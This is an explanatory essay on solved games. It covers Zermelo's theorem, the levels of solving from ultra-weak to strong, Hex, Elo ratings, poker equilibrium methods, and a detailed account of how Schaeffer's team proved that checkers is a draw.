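# Solved games, chess, and when human judgement stops adding value to machine decisions

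## Games, perfect play and the comparison of checkers with chess

Computer programs now play both checkers (called draughts in Britain) and chess far better than any person does, but nobody has solved chess. A game is solved once someone has proved the result of perfect play, meaning play in which neither side makes a mistake. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) announced a proof that checkers ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly.

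Garry Kasparov, who was world chess champion when he lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997, compares the two games in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). He recalls that some people then expected a computer to find a certain win from the first move, or to prove that the best play always ends in a draw. He thought neither would ever happen. Chess, he writes, was "far too complex to be definitively solved" with any technology then conceivable, although its "looked-down-upon cousin", checkers, had recently been solved. Yet towards the end of the essay he says of the early researchers' problem of playing better chess that "it has been solved". The two remarks are compatible because he uses "solved" in two senses. Programmers had built machines that beat the best people, but they had not proved what perfect play leads to.

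The same essay describes people and computers playing chess as partners, which raises the question of whether a machine must play perfectly before a human partner stops being useful. The contrast with checkers makes this question precise. Suppose a person consults a program and makes the final decision. If the program plays perfectly, the person has no mistakes to correct. A program that is merely superhuman may still make mistakes, but the person can correct them only if he can recognize them. A human partner could therefore have nothing to add long before anyone solved chess, or could remain useful until then. Deciding between these answers requires knowing how perfect play differs from very strong play.

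### Working backwards from the end of a game

In checkers and chess, the players take turns, no dice or other chance events are involved, and both players can see everything that bears on the game. Game theorists call this last property perfect information. Kasparov contrasts chess with poker, where hidden cards allow bluffing and chance affects the result.

A game tree shows all the ways such a game might go. The starting position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each complete game is a path from the root to a finished position. The tree for chess is unmanageably large, so a smaller game is a better example. The University of Colorado's *Game Theory* (2015), a classroom worksheet, describes a game in which two players take turns removing one or two counters from a row, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With two counters, the tree has two paths. The first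 player either takes both and wins, or takes one and loses when the opponent takes the other.

With more counters, it is easier to work backwards from the end of the game. An empty pile is a loss for the player whose turn it is, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. The value of each larger pile then depends on the values of the smaller piles a player can leave.

| Counters left | Value for the player to move | Reason |
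|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loss | The opponent took the last counter |
| 1 | Win | Take one |
| 2 | Win | Take two |
| 3 | Loss | Any move leaves 2 or 1, and the opponent wins from both |
| 4 | Win | Take one, leaving 3 |
| 5 | Win | Take two, leaving 3 |
| 6 | Loss | Any move leaves 5 or 4, and the opponent wins from both |

The losing piles are the multiples of three. When a player takes one or two counters from such a pile, the opponent replies by taking enough to bring the total removed in that round to three. The same player therefore keeps facing a multiple of three until the pile is empty and he has lost. From any other pile, the player to move puts the opponent in that situation by taking the remainder after division by three. With 100 counters, for example, he takes one, leaving 99.

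A position's game-theoretic value is the result when neither side makes a mistake. In the counter game this is always a win or a loss for the player to move, while in checkers and chess it can also be a draw. Perfect play never gives up this value, but a perfect player can still lose. For example, someone who must move with six counters on the table will lose whatever he does if the opponent makes no mistake.

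The example also shows that a game can have far more ways to play out than positions. From six counters there are 13 ways the game can go, but only seven positions, counting the empty pile. From 30 counters there are 1,346,269 ways and 31 positions. Backward reasoning needs one small calculation per position, however many paths lead there. Kasparov gives 10⁴⁰ as the number of legal chess positions and 10¹²⁰ as the number of possible games, and repeats the comparison of the number of games with the number of atoms in the universe. That comparison overstates the difficulty of solving chess, because the usual estimate for the atoms, around 10⁸⁰, is far smaller than the number of games but far larger than the number of positions. Still, on these rough figures chess has about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as many positions as checkers, which Schaeffer and colleagues put at about 5 × 10²⁰.

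Nor does anyone know a shortcut for either game like the multiple-of-three rule, which replaces the whole table with one division.

### Zermelo's theorem

In a 1913 paper, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of any chess position could at least be defined mathematically, without appeal to a "perfect player" or any other psychological notion. The paper is the source of what game theorists now call Zermelo's theorem. For chess, the theorem means that exactly one of three things is true of every position: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. The same holds for checkers and any other game of this kind with a finite number of positions. Zermelo counted two positions with the same arrangement of pieces as different if a different player was to move, or if a player had already castled in one of them (castling is a move of king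 and rook together that each side may make once).

A modern proof extends the method of the counter game:

1. Take every position in which one side has already won, and mark it as a loss for the other side.
2. Mark a position as a win for the player to move if at least one of his moves leads to a position that is a loss for the opponent.
3. Mark it as a loss if all of his moves lead to positions that are wins for the opponent.
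4. Repeat the second and third steps until they produce no new marks. With finitely many positions, this must happen eventually.

Some positions may remain without a mark. In such a position either the game has already ended in a draw, or the player to move has no move that wins and at least one that does not lose, because otherwise the position would have a mark. The move that does not lose takes him to another unmarked position, where the opponent is in the same situation. Both players can therefore avoid losing for as long as they like, and the value is a draw. (Zermelo likewise treated a game that went on for ever as a draw.)

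Zermelo did not use backward reasoning, although many textbooks have said he did. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated his paper into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found no such reasoning in it. The earliest proof of this kind they could identify was in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. Zermelo was more interested in how long a win takes. He claimed that a player who can force a win never needs more moves than the game has positions. If the win took longer, he argued, some position would occur twice, and the winner could have won sooner by playing the first time as he did the second.

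In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König pointed out a gap in Zermelo's argument. The loser might also play differently the first time, so the winner could not count on the game taking the same course. Zermelo supplied a new proof, which König printed with his own paper. László Kalmár, another Hungarian, then showed that Zermelo's original idea of avoiding repetition could still work, and stated the division into wins, losses and draws in its now familiar form.

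The theorem itself is secure, but historians differ a little on how much of it to credit to Zermelo. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, finds that the three-way division follows from Zermelo's claims, but that his arguments for them were incomplete. He did not show that when White cannot hold out beyond a certain number of moves, Black must have a strategy that wins within that number. Larson still considers the division the most significant contribution of Zermelo's paper, whereas Schwalbe and Walker say that it covers only a minor part of what Zermelo did.

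The theorem guarantees that the starting position of chess has a value, and the marking procedure could find it in principle, but there are too many positions to work through in practice. Zermelo left the value open and added that an exact answer would deprive chess of its character as a game. More than a century later, the question is still open for chess, while the 2007 proof answered it for checkers.

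### The rules of checkers that matter

Schaeffer's team solved the version of checkers popular in North America and much of the Commonwealth. The game uses only the 32 dark squares of an 8-by-8 board, and each side starts with 12 pieces. An ordinary piece moves one square diagonally forward. When it reaches the far side, it becomes a king, which can also move backward. A piece captures by jumping over an adjacent enemy piece to an empty square directly behind it, and it must keep jumping if it can. A player wins by capturing all the opponent's pieces or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

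Captures are compulsory in checkers, even when they lose the game, and a player with several available must choose one of them. In chess, a player may usually decline a capture. Compulsory capture makes checkers much easier to analyse, for two reasons.

The rule that a player must capture when possible often leaves very little choice. Checkers players number the dark squares from 1 to 32. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example in which Black, who moves first, opens with 9–13 and White answers 22–17. Black can now jump the piece White just moved, and that capture is Black's only legal move, so an analyst has no alternatives to examine at that point in the tree.

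Forced captures also quickly reduce the number of pieces, and positions with few pieces are the ones a computer can solve by working backwards from the end of the game. The Alberta team did this for all positions with up to ten pieces.

Tournament checkers players find the ordinary starting position dull and rarely begin from it. Organisers instead draw the first three ply at random, a ply being a single move by one player. A proof about the ordinary starting position does not necessarily give the value of every tournament opening.

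### Engines, evaluations and ratings

An engine is a program that plays a game. Most chess engines search ahead through the game tree, but they usually cannot reach the end of the game, so they stop after some number of ply and estimate how good each resulting position is, which is called a heuristic evaluation. The engine then works backwards from these estimates, much as one would from finished games. It assumes that each side will choose the move with the best estimate for itself, and plays the move that comes out highest.

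Kasparov describes how engines of his time made the estimate. Programmers gave each piece and each feature of the position a numerical value, and the engine added these up. A conventional scale counts a pawn as 1, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Deep Blue could go through about 200 million possibilities a second this way. Since about 2020 the leading chess engines have used a small neural network, trained on large numbers of positions, to produce the number, which is still an estimate.

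The game-theoretic value of a chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. An evaluation of +0.7, which might mean that White is better off by a little less than a pawn, is at best a good indication of which of these it is. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same distinction when they list programs for chess, checkers, Othello and Scrabble that play above human strength but not perfectly. They describe solving a game as "replacing the heuristics with perfection".

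In the counter game with seven counters, the winning move is to take one, and the win takes five ply to complete. An engine that searches only two ply will not reach the end of any game. If it evaluates all unfinished games as even, it cannot distinguish the winning move from the losing one. If it instead evaluates every multiple of three as lost for the player to move, it needs to search only one ply to play perfectly. Deeper search and better evaluation can each make up for weakness in the other, which is why an engine can become extremely strong without proving anything.

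Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction of the score, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Players with equal ratings should each score 0.5 per game on average. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 0.76, rising to about 0.91 at 400 points and 0.99 at 800. After each game, the rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the factor is 20, a player who was expected to score 0.76 but draws loses about five points.

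Ratings compare players with one another and have no fixed value for perfect play, so no rating, however high, can show that an engine plays perfectly. If perfect play in a game leads to a draw, two perfect players will draw every time and their ratings will stay level. How far a perfect player's rating rises above the rest depends on how often the other players make losing mistakes.

A rating also measures results over whole games. A grandmaster rated 800 points below an engine can expect to score about one point in a hundred games against it. Such a low score is a reason to doubt his advice, but it does not show whether he could recognise the occasional position in which the engine is about to make a mistake. A human partner who makes the final decision needs only that narrower skill.

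## What it means for a game to be solved

"Solved" can mean knowing only which side should win a game or knowing the right move in every position. In his doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) found no consensus about the word and set out three definitions. Paul Colley had suggested the names "ultra-weakly solved" and "weakly solved", and Donald Michie "strongly solved". Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proposed a level between weak and strong, which he defined formally in *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024).

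| Level | What is known | What a player gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The value of the starting position | He knows which side to choose, but not how to play it | Hex on large boards |
| Weak | That value, and a strategy that secures it against any opponent | He never does worse than the value in a game from the start | Checkers |
| Semi-strong | The same, and the correct reply after any mistake by the opponent | He also keeps whatever the opponent's mistakes give him | Othello on a 6-by-6 board |
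| Strong | The value of every position that can arise | He can take over any position, however badly both sides have played, and get the best result from it | Tic-tac-toe |

Allis counted a game as solved only if it was at least weakly solved, because a program with just an ultra-weak solution may not be able to play the game.

### Hex and the stolen strategy

Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. Its board is a diamond of hexagonal cells. Two players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and the stones never move or leave the board. Each player owns two opposite edges and wins by joining them with a chain of his stones. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so the game cannot end in a draw.

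The proof that the first player wins goes by the name of strategy stealing:

1. Hex is finite and has no draws, so by Zermelo's theorem either the first player can force a win or the second player can.
2. Suppose the second player can, and call his winning strategy S.
3. The first player puts his opening stone anywhere. He then ignores it, pretends to be the second player, and answers each of the opponent's moves as S prescribes.
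4. At some point S may require the cell where the ignored stone already stands. He counts that stone as the required move, places his new stone on any empty cell, and ignores the new one instead.
5. The extra stone cannot harm him. It may help his own chain or deny the opponent a cell, but it can never break a chain he has made.
6. The first player therefore wins by using S. But the real second player could use S as well, and he would also win. They cannot both win, so S does not exist.
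7. Only the first possibility remains, and the first player can force a win.

This argument proves who wins without identifying a winning move. The only strategy in it is S, which it proves does not exist. The word "anywhere" in the third step does not mean that every opening stone wins, because that step relies on the false assumption that S exists.

A two-by-two board is small enough to check. Its two middle cells touch each other and both of the remaining cells, which lie in the sharp corners and do not touch each other. If the first player starts on a middle cell, he wins, because his stone lies on one of his edges and touches both cells on the opposite edge, and the opponent can block only one of them. If he starts in a sharp corner, he loses, because the opponent can block him with a middle cell and then win in the same way. Large boards have too many possibilities for anyone to check,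 and the winning strategy remains unknown.

The argument does not work for chess or checkers. Both games allow draws, so ruling out a win for the second player would still leave two possible values. More seriously, an extra move can hurt the player who makes it. A chess player sometimes loses only because he must move when he would rather pass, as does a player who faces three counters in the counter game.

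### What a weak solution leaves out

A weak solution includes a strategy for each side. Allis worked out that a program with these strategies cannot lose a match in which it plays both sides equally often. If perfect play leads to a draw, the program never loses a game. If perfect play leads to a win for the first player, the program wins every game in which it moves first, so at worst it loses the other half and ties the match.

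The strategy need only secure the value of the *starting* position, however, so it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistake. The counter game with six counters, for example, is lost for the first player. He can do no worse than lose however he plays, so a weak solution may give him any moves at all. Suppose he takes one counter and the opponent mistakenly takes one too, leaving four. The first player could now win by taking one. A program that took two instead would lose, but it would still satisfy the definition.

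The same thing happens in drawn games. Tic-tac-toe is a draw, but if the first player opens in the centre and the second replies on the middle of a side, the first player can force a win. Someone who has only weakly solved the game need not know how, because a reply that keeps the draw is good enough.

Checkers is in this condition. To show that White can always draw, a proof must consider every move Black might make, but only one adequate reply to each. Once a reply is known to secure at least a draw, the proof doesn't have to establish whether that reply or another would win. The published proof gives an exact value, a draw, for only one of Black's seven possible first moves, 9–13. For the other six, it shows only that Black can do no better than draw. Some of these moves may be losing mistakes, but the proof doesn't settle this because the value of the game doesn't depend on it. Schaeffer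 and colleagues write that if one side makes a losing mistake, their proof tree "may not necessarily show how to win".

The gap closes once play reaches the team's ten-piece databases. If the opponent makes a mistake before then, the program may fail to exploit it. It can still look for a win by ordinary search, and will often find one, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Reports of the result tended to miss this. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) credited the team with a file of every legal position and the moves that win or draw in it. That would be a strong solution, but the databases cover only about one position in 13 million. Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* called the game weakly solved, but described the solution as a calculation that begins with ten pieces on the board, when the proof begins with all 24. Epstein (2022),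 in *Playing for More than the Win*, warns that games announced as "solved" have typically been only weakly solved.

### Semi-strong and strong solutions

Takizawa's 2023 paper announced a weak solution of ordinary 8-by-8 Othello, which he found to be a draw, but he could not guarantee that his program would take advantage of an opponent's blunder. He thought a strong solution was out of reach. He suggested that many players would want a program that always makes the best move, and he proposed the name "semi-strong solving" for this.

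The 2024 definition imagines a game between a perfect player and a free player, who may make any legal move. If several moves are equally good, a fixed rule decides which of them the perfect player chooses. The definition then picks out the positions that can occur in such a game:

1. The starting position is included.
2. If the free player is to move in an included position, every position he can move to is included.
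3. If the perfect player is to move, only the position after his chosen move is included.

A game is semi-strongly solved when we know the value of every included position and the perfect player's move in each position where it is his turn. This must hold both when he moves first and when he moves second.

The definition leaves out positions that arise only after both players have made mistakes, and positions that the perfect player could have reached by an equally good move but avoids under the fixed rule. A user who wants to play perfectly from the start never needs these positions, but one who has already made a mistake or wants to analyse somebody else's game may well need them.

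Takizawa's example is Othello on a 6-by-6 board, which he solved semi-strongly on a single workstation. When he tried to list every position that could arise, as a strong solution requires, he ran out of storage after more than four trillion. An earlier workshop paper reported a strong solution of this game, but he knew of no published data that would let others check it. For Connect Four, he calculated that a semi-strong solution involves about 9,000 times fewer positions than a strong one and only about five times more than a weak one.

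A strong solution has no such exclusions. Allis's examples include tic-tac-toe and many chess endgames. His definition requires a strategy for every legal position, while Schaeffer and colleagues require the result of every position that can arise. The two definitions differ slightly in games where positions can recur, because a player who knows only that a position is won could move from one won position to another without ever finishing the game. He also needs some way of making progress, such as a record of how many moves each win takes.

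The levels form a strict order:

- **Strong implies semi-strong.** Someone who knows the value of every position that can arise knows the values of all the included positions, which are a subset. He also knows the values of all the positions one move further on, so he can pick the best move by comparing them.
- **Semi-strong implies weak.** If the perfect player follows his known moves from the start, the game never leaves the included positions, whatever the opponent does. None of his moves gives up the value, so he ends with at least the value he began with. The argument applies to either side.
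- **Weak implies ultra-weak.** Allis's proof is to let the solving program play one game against itself. Neither side can do worse than the value, so the result must be the value.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Hex on large boards has an ultra-weak solution but no known weak one, and the checkers proof is not a semi-strong solution.

### Solutions that are too large, or missing

If the definition of a weak solution were taken literally, chess would count as weakly solved. A short program could find the best move by searching the whole game tree, although in practice it would never finish. Allis excluded such cases by requiring a strategy to run "under reasonable resources", by which he meant roughly a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes of computation per move. He admitted that the limit was debatable.

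Checkers passes this test, although the team did not have the many tens of terabytes needed to store every line of the proof down to the databases. They stored only the top of the tree, about ten million positions. A user who goes beyond it must wait roughly two minutes per search while the program recalculates the rest.

Othello is a closer case. Takizawa wrote that his 2023 result was "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, because his program needs a great deal of computation in some positions. He thought the resources were still reasonable, given how quickly personal computers improve. On this view, a faster computer can make a game count as solved, which is awkward for what looks like a mathematical property. Takizawa's 2024 paper avoids this difficulty by leaving resources out of the definition and stating them separately. To exclude the endless chess program, Takizawa instead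 requires that the values and moves have actually been determined, not merely that some procedure would determine them.

A second hard case is a game whose value is known although no program can play it perfectly. If a mathematician proved, with an argument as indirect as the one for Hex, that chess is a draw, chess would be ultra-weakly solved. Engines would play no differently, because the proof would not give them a new way to avoid losing. Allis would not have called the game solved, and his standard is more useful for judging whether a machine's moves can be improved.

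Expert opinion, however confident, does not make a game even ultra-weakly solved. Checkers grandmasters believed for decades that their game was a draw, but nobody proved it until 2007.

### Poker, where the value is an average

All of this assumes perfect information and no chance. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes a form of poker as "essentially weakly solved", and both adverbs need explaining.

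In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the other players. "Heads-up" means there are two players, and "limit" means the size of each bet is fixed. According to the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), heads-up limit hold'em has fewer possible situations than checkers but is much harder for a computer because the players cannot see each other's cards.

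Unlike the value of a checkers position, the value of poker is an average, because even the best player in the world loses a hand when the cards are bad enough. It is the average amount a player can guarantee per hand over many hands, whatever the opponent does. To guarantee it, he usually has to vary his play at random. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent, and nobody can guarantee more than that. Game theorists call a pair of such strategies a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only his own.

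Hidden cards also disrupt working backwards. Whether to call a bet with a middling hand depends on how often the opponent bluffs, and how often he should bluff depends on how often people call. A player must also act the same way in all the situations he cannot tell apart, which differ only in the opponent's cards. Each group of such situations is called an information set, and this game has 1.38 × 10¹³ of them, according to lecture slides from Swarthmore College.

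Bowling's team therefore had their program play against itself repeatedly, using a method they called CFR+, rather than proving values one position at a time. For each information set and each possible action, the program kept a running total of regret, meaning how much better it would have done by choosing that action there. It then chose actions with larger totals more often. An earlier version of the method let totals fall far below zero, so an action with a bad history could take a long time to come back into use. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so the program tries the action again as soon as it starts to do well. The team split the game into 110,565 subgames and spread them over 199 machines.

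Repeating this brings the strategy closer to an equilibrium but does not reach it exactly, which is why the word "essentially" appears. The remaining error is measured by exploitability, the average amount per hand that the strategy would lose to an opponent who knew it completely and played the best counter-strategy. If someone plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 34 games in a hundred and loses 33, so the exploitability is 0.01 per game.

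In poker the calculation is enormous but follows the same idea. With one player's strategy fixed, finding the best reply is a problem for one player only, and a computer can solve it by working backwards. The result for the Alberta strategy was below one thousandth of a big blind per hand, averaged over the two seats. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets the players must make before they see any shared cards.)

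Bowling treated an error this small as negligible because a perfect opponent could play for a lifetime and still not be able to say with 95% confidence that he was winning. An opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. An edge of a thousandth of a big blind per hand would bring him some 61,000 big blinds. But if the result of one hand typically varies by about five big blinds, luck alone could easily move the total by 39,000 in either direction.

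The 95% in this definition refers to the imaginary opponent's uncertainty, not to uncertainty about the result. The bound on the error comes from a calculation over the whole game, and it also limits how far the game's true value can be from the team's estimate. Other slides from Swarthmore College report that the dealer has an advantage of about a tenth of a big blind per hand. This is roughly a hundred times the error, so even without an exact figure, Bowling and colleagues could claim to have proved what poker players had long believed, that the dealer has the advantage.

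"Weakly" means much the same here as in checkers. The strategy protects its user against every opponent, but it isn't designed to exploit a bad one. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays each option a third of the time breaks even against an opponent who always chooses rock, while a player who notices the pattern can win every game.

### Solved, superhuman and dull

Checkers, like chess today, once had superhuman programs but no solution. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that Schaeffer's program had surpassed human players more than a decade before his proof. Epstein describes giving up on perfect decisions as the first compromise programmers made to reach expert play.

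A program can play perfectly without being superhuman. A perfect tic-tac-toe program is no stronger than a careful adult, since every game between them is a draw.

Whether people still enjoy a solved game is a separate question. Some reactions to the checkers proof echoed Zermelo's view that an exact answer would spoil chess as a game. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers solved* (2007) told readers that they might need a new game for their computers, because checkers would now "only frustrate you". But Ernest Hall, a roboticist at the University of Cincinnati, told Live Science that people had kept enjoying chess after a computer beat the world champion, and that he expected the same of checkers. Both predictions were made when the news broke, before anyone could count how many people kept playing.

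Hall has the better argument, because a solution changes a game between two people only if they can use it at the board. Anyone can learn the multiple-of-three rule in a minute, and the counter game then stops being entertaining. Players can't use the checkers solution that way. The Checker Maven's *Checkers Has Been Solved* (2007), written for players, observed that anyone could now draw every game, given a very powerful computer, an enormous database and some sophisticated code.

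Players can also find a game dull without any proof, as tournament checkers players already did with the ordinary starting position. The physicist Sean Carroll wrote in Preposterous Universe's *A Simple Form of Poker “Essentially” Solved* that real people almost never play heads-up limit hold'em. They prefer games with more players or no limit on the bets, which are much harder to solve.

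## How checkers was solved

Jonathan Schaeffer and his group at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw. They worked backwards from finished games to compute the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forward from the opening moves until every line needed for the proof reached a position whose value they knew.

Neither method would have been enough alone. A table of all 5 × 10²⁰ positions would have taken up about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression, which was impractical in 2007. A forward search without any table would have visited about 10²¹ positions, even on assumptions the team called unreasonably optimistic. Combining the methods cut the forward search to about 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game.

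Schaeffer and Lake (1996) set out the plan in *Solving the Game of Checkers* and explained that much of the saving comes from what a proof can leave out. If each player always has three moves and a game lasts six ply, there are 729 ways to play it. A proof for one side needs only one adequate move at each of that side's turns, so it covers just 27 of them, the square root of 729. Showing that the game is a draw takes two such proofs, one that Black can avoid losing and one that White can. On this reasoning, Schaeffer and Lake thought a proof for checkers might need as few as 10⁹ of the roughly 10¹⁸ plausible positions, but they added that the hard part was knowing which ones.

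### From 1989 to 2007

People called checkers solved long before it was. In 1962 a program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won a single game against Robert Nealy, who advertised himself as a master. The press publicized the win so heavily that researchers came to consider checkers finished and switched to chess, according to Schaeffer and Lake. Nealy had made a trivial mistake in that game, and a year later he won a match against the program without losing a game.

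Schaeffer began his project in 1989. He told Scientific American that he had "naively thought" he could solve the game, soon found that it had too many positions, and set out to beat the world champion instead. His program, Chinook, became famous for its matches against that champion, Marion Tinsley. The endgame databases that the team built to strengthen Chinook later became the lower half of the proof. They covered four pieces in 1989, six in 1990 and eight by the middle of the decade. (The team's own accounts date the eight-piece set variously to 1993, 1994 and 1996.)

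The computers of the time could not handle the nine-piece databases. According to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, the first attempt to solve checkers was unsuccessful and stopped in 1997. When the team started again in 2001, it recomputed the eight-piece databases in a month, a task that had originally taken seven years. The forward search went into production in 2004, and the ten-piece databases were ready in 2005.

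By then the forward search had solved its first opening, the White Doctor, which leaves Black with a large disadvantage from the start. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues reported that result in *Solving Checkers* in 2005 and thought they could finish the game within a year if they had enough computers. It took about two years, and the program solved the last branches in late April 2007. *Science* published the proof on 19 July.

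### Backward from the last piece

The team built the databases by retrograde analysis. This is the marking procedure from the proof of Zermelo's theorem, applied first to positions with one piece, then two, and so on. There are 120 positions with one piece. An ordinary piece can stand on 28 squares, because it becomes a king on the last row, and a king can stand on all 32. That makes 60 positions for each colour, and the side with the piece has won in all of them.

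A position with two pieces leads either to one of these or to a repetition, which counts as a draw. Suppose each side has one ordinary piece, and recall that Black moves towards the higher-numbered squares:

1. Black is to move with his piece on 13, White's piece is on 17, and square 22 behind it is empty. Black must jump, and White has nothing left. The position is a win for Black.
2. White is to move with his piece on 21, and Black's piece is on 13. White's only move is to 17, which gives the first position. This one is therefore a loss for White.
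3. Black is to move with his piece on 9, and White's piece is on 21. Black can move to 13, which gives the second position, so he wins.

Checkers has almost 35 trillion positions with ten pieces, too many to compute at once. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes how the rules let the team divide the work. Captured pieces never return, so the program can solve positions with fewer pieces first. Kings never turn back into ordinary pieces, so among positions with the same number of pieces, it can start with those that have more kings. Ordinary pieces never retreat, so it can solve positions where they are further advanced before those where they are further back. The team divided the positions with five pieces on each side into 630 slices this way.

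Within a slice, the program first looked up the result of every capture in the databases for fewer pieces. Because captures are compulsory, this typically settled more than 60% of the positions. It then looked up the results of moves that advanced a side's leading ordinary piece, since those led into slices it had already finished. Finally, it repeated the marking procedure on the remaining positions until a pass changed nothing, which took more than 180 passes for some slices.

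The complete databases hold 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes, or about 154 positions per byte. The team achieved this by storing only whether each position was a win, a loss or a draw, and not how long the win would take. As a result, Chinook might reach a won position and keep moving without getting closer to the win, although the team had not seen this happen. Such wins can be very long, and one position with ten pieces takes 279 ply to win.

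The team also discarded the values of positions in which either side could capture if it were to move, because a short search could recover them. They filled each gap with whatever value would continue the surrounding run of equal values. The file then recorded little more than the lengths of the runs. A simple rule predicted the value of the next run from the run before last, and it was right about 95% of the time, so the file marked only the exceptions.

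### Choosing what to prove next

In the forward search, a program called the proof-tree manager stored the unfinished proof and chose which positions to investigate. Solvers on other machines investigated them and returned a proved value, a bound such as "at least a draw", or only an estimate. The manager sent out several hundred positions at a time to keep those machines busy.

The manager chose which positions to examine using proof-number search, which Allis describes in his thesis. The method answers a yes-or-no question about a position, such as whether Black can win. The proof number is the smallest number of unexamined positions that would have to turn out favourably to establish a yes, and the disproof number is the smallest number that would have to turn out unfavourably to establish a no.

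Suppose Black is to move in position P and has two moves, leading to A and B. White has three replies in A but only one in B, a forced capture. Nobody has yet examined the positions after those replies, so each counts as 1.

| Position | Player to move | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | 3, because Black must win after every reply | 1, because one good reply is enough for White |
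| B | White | 1 | 1 |
| P | Black | 1, the smaller of 3 and 1 | 2, because White must have an answer to both moves |

Proving a win takes the least work through B, so the search examines the reply there. If the reply leads to a position that the database lists as a win for Black, P is a proven win and the search doesn't need to examine A. If it leads to a draw, B doesn't win for Black, so the numbers for P become 3 and 1 and the search moves to A.

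Proof-number search works best when some positions offer many moves and others few. Apart from captures, checkers positions do not differ much in the number of moves they offer. In early trials, Schaeffer and Lake found that alpha-beta, a more conventional search, was usually much faster, though proof-number search was occasionally faster by an enormous margin. The team combined the two. The manager used Chinook's estimates to set the initial numbers instead of starting every position at 1. It also added a penalty when both sides had a king, because such positions tend to be harder to prove.

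### Two ways of examining a position

A solver first ran Chinook's alpha-beta search, which avoids work that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose Black is considering two moves, and White's best reply to the first leaves Black with a score of +20. The program then turns to the second move, and the first reply it examines leaves Black with −30. White can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −30 to Black, and the program can skip the other replies.

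If each position has *b* moves, a full search to a depth of *d* ply visits about *b*ᵈ positions, while alpha-beta visits about *b*ᵈᐟ² at best. With eight moves per position and a depth of 20 ply, the best case is roughly a billion positions instead of a billion billion. To achieve this, the program must examine the strongest moves first.

Chinook had a target of 15 seconds per position and looked 17 to 23 ply ahead. It usually returned an estimate, and occasionally a proved win or loss. If it found no proof, the solver could run a second program for 100 seconds. This program used df-pn, a version of proof-number search that needs less memory. The ordinary version stores its whole search tree, while df-pn follows one branch until another looks easier to settle and keeps earlier results in a table of limited size. It may repeat some work, but using it left more memory for the endgame databases.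 Access to the databases was the bottleneck. In the White Doctor computation, the processors rarely ran above 10% of capacity because they were waiting for the disks.

The second program, df-pn, usually tried the easier proof first. If Chinook rated the player to move as far ahead, df-pn started by trying to rule out a loss for that player. This was usually easier than proving a win, and in a game that everyone expected to be a draw, it was often all the manager needed.

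### Raising the threshold

The manager built the proof in stages, at first treating any sufficiently one-sided score as if it were a proved result. In the White Doctor computation, an ordinary piece was worth 100 points and the threshold started at 125. A position with a score of 140 in Black's favour therefore counted as a likely win, and the manager put it aside.

Once the proof was complete on those assumptions, the threshold rose by five points and the manager went back to any position that no longer qualified. It would return to the position with a score of 140 when the threshold reached 145. The threshold kept rising until no estimate counted as a win or loss, and every result the proof relied on had to be proved. This let the team find the outline of a proof before spending effort on details that might turn out to be irrelevant.

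The outline for the White Doctor took one month. The team then spent eight months raising the threshold and checking for bugs, and a later correction took until January 2005. Most of the computing went into positions that experts would have considered decided. A player who is losing badly can delay entering the databases by repeatedly giving up pieces for nothing, and the program had to follow all these lines to the end.

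### Nineteen openings

Black has seven possible first moves, and the proof needed the exact value of only one of them, 9–13. White has seven replies. One of them, 22–17, forces Black to capture, and the solvers proved that the resulting position is a draw. White can therefore get at least a draw against 9–13.

One of White's other six replies might still win, so the team had to find an answer to each that gave Black at least a draw. After 21–17, for example, Black can play 5–9, which leads to a draw. Black may have a better move, but that would only give White another reason to avoid 21–17. The team also found drawing answers to the other five replies. White can do no better than a draw, and neither can Black, so 9–13 is a draw.

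Since Black already had a draw, the team only had to determine whether any of Black's other six first moves wins. One sound White reply to each was enough to show that it does not. For five of the six, the team chose a reply that forced Black to capture, which left only one option to consider for the third move.

The exception was 12–16. White could force a capture there too, by playing 23–19, but human analysts believed that this line wins for Black, and the team's preliminary analysis supported this, so the team chose 24–19 instead. This leaves Black seven legal moves, and the solvers had to show that none of them wins.

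| Black's first move | Openings solved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | 7, one for each White reply | Draw |
| 9–14, 10–14, 10–15, 11–15, 11–16 | 5, one for each first move | Black cannot win |
| 12–16 | 7, one for each Black move after 24–19 | Black cannot win |

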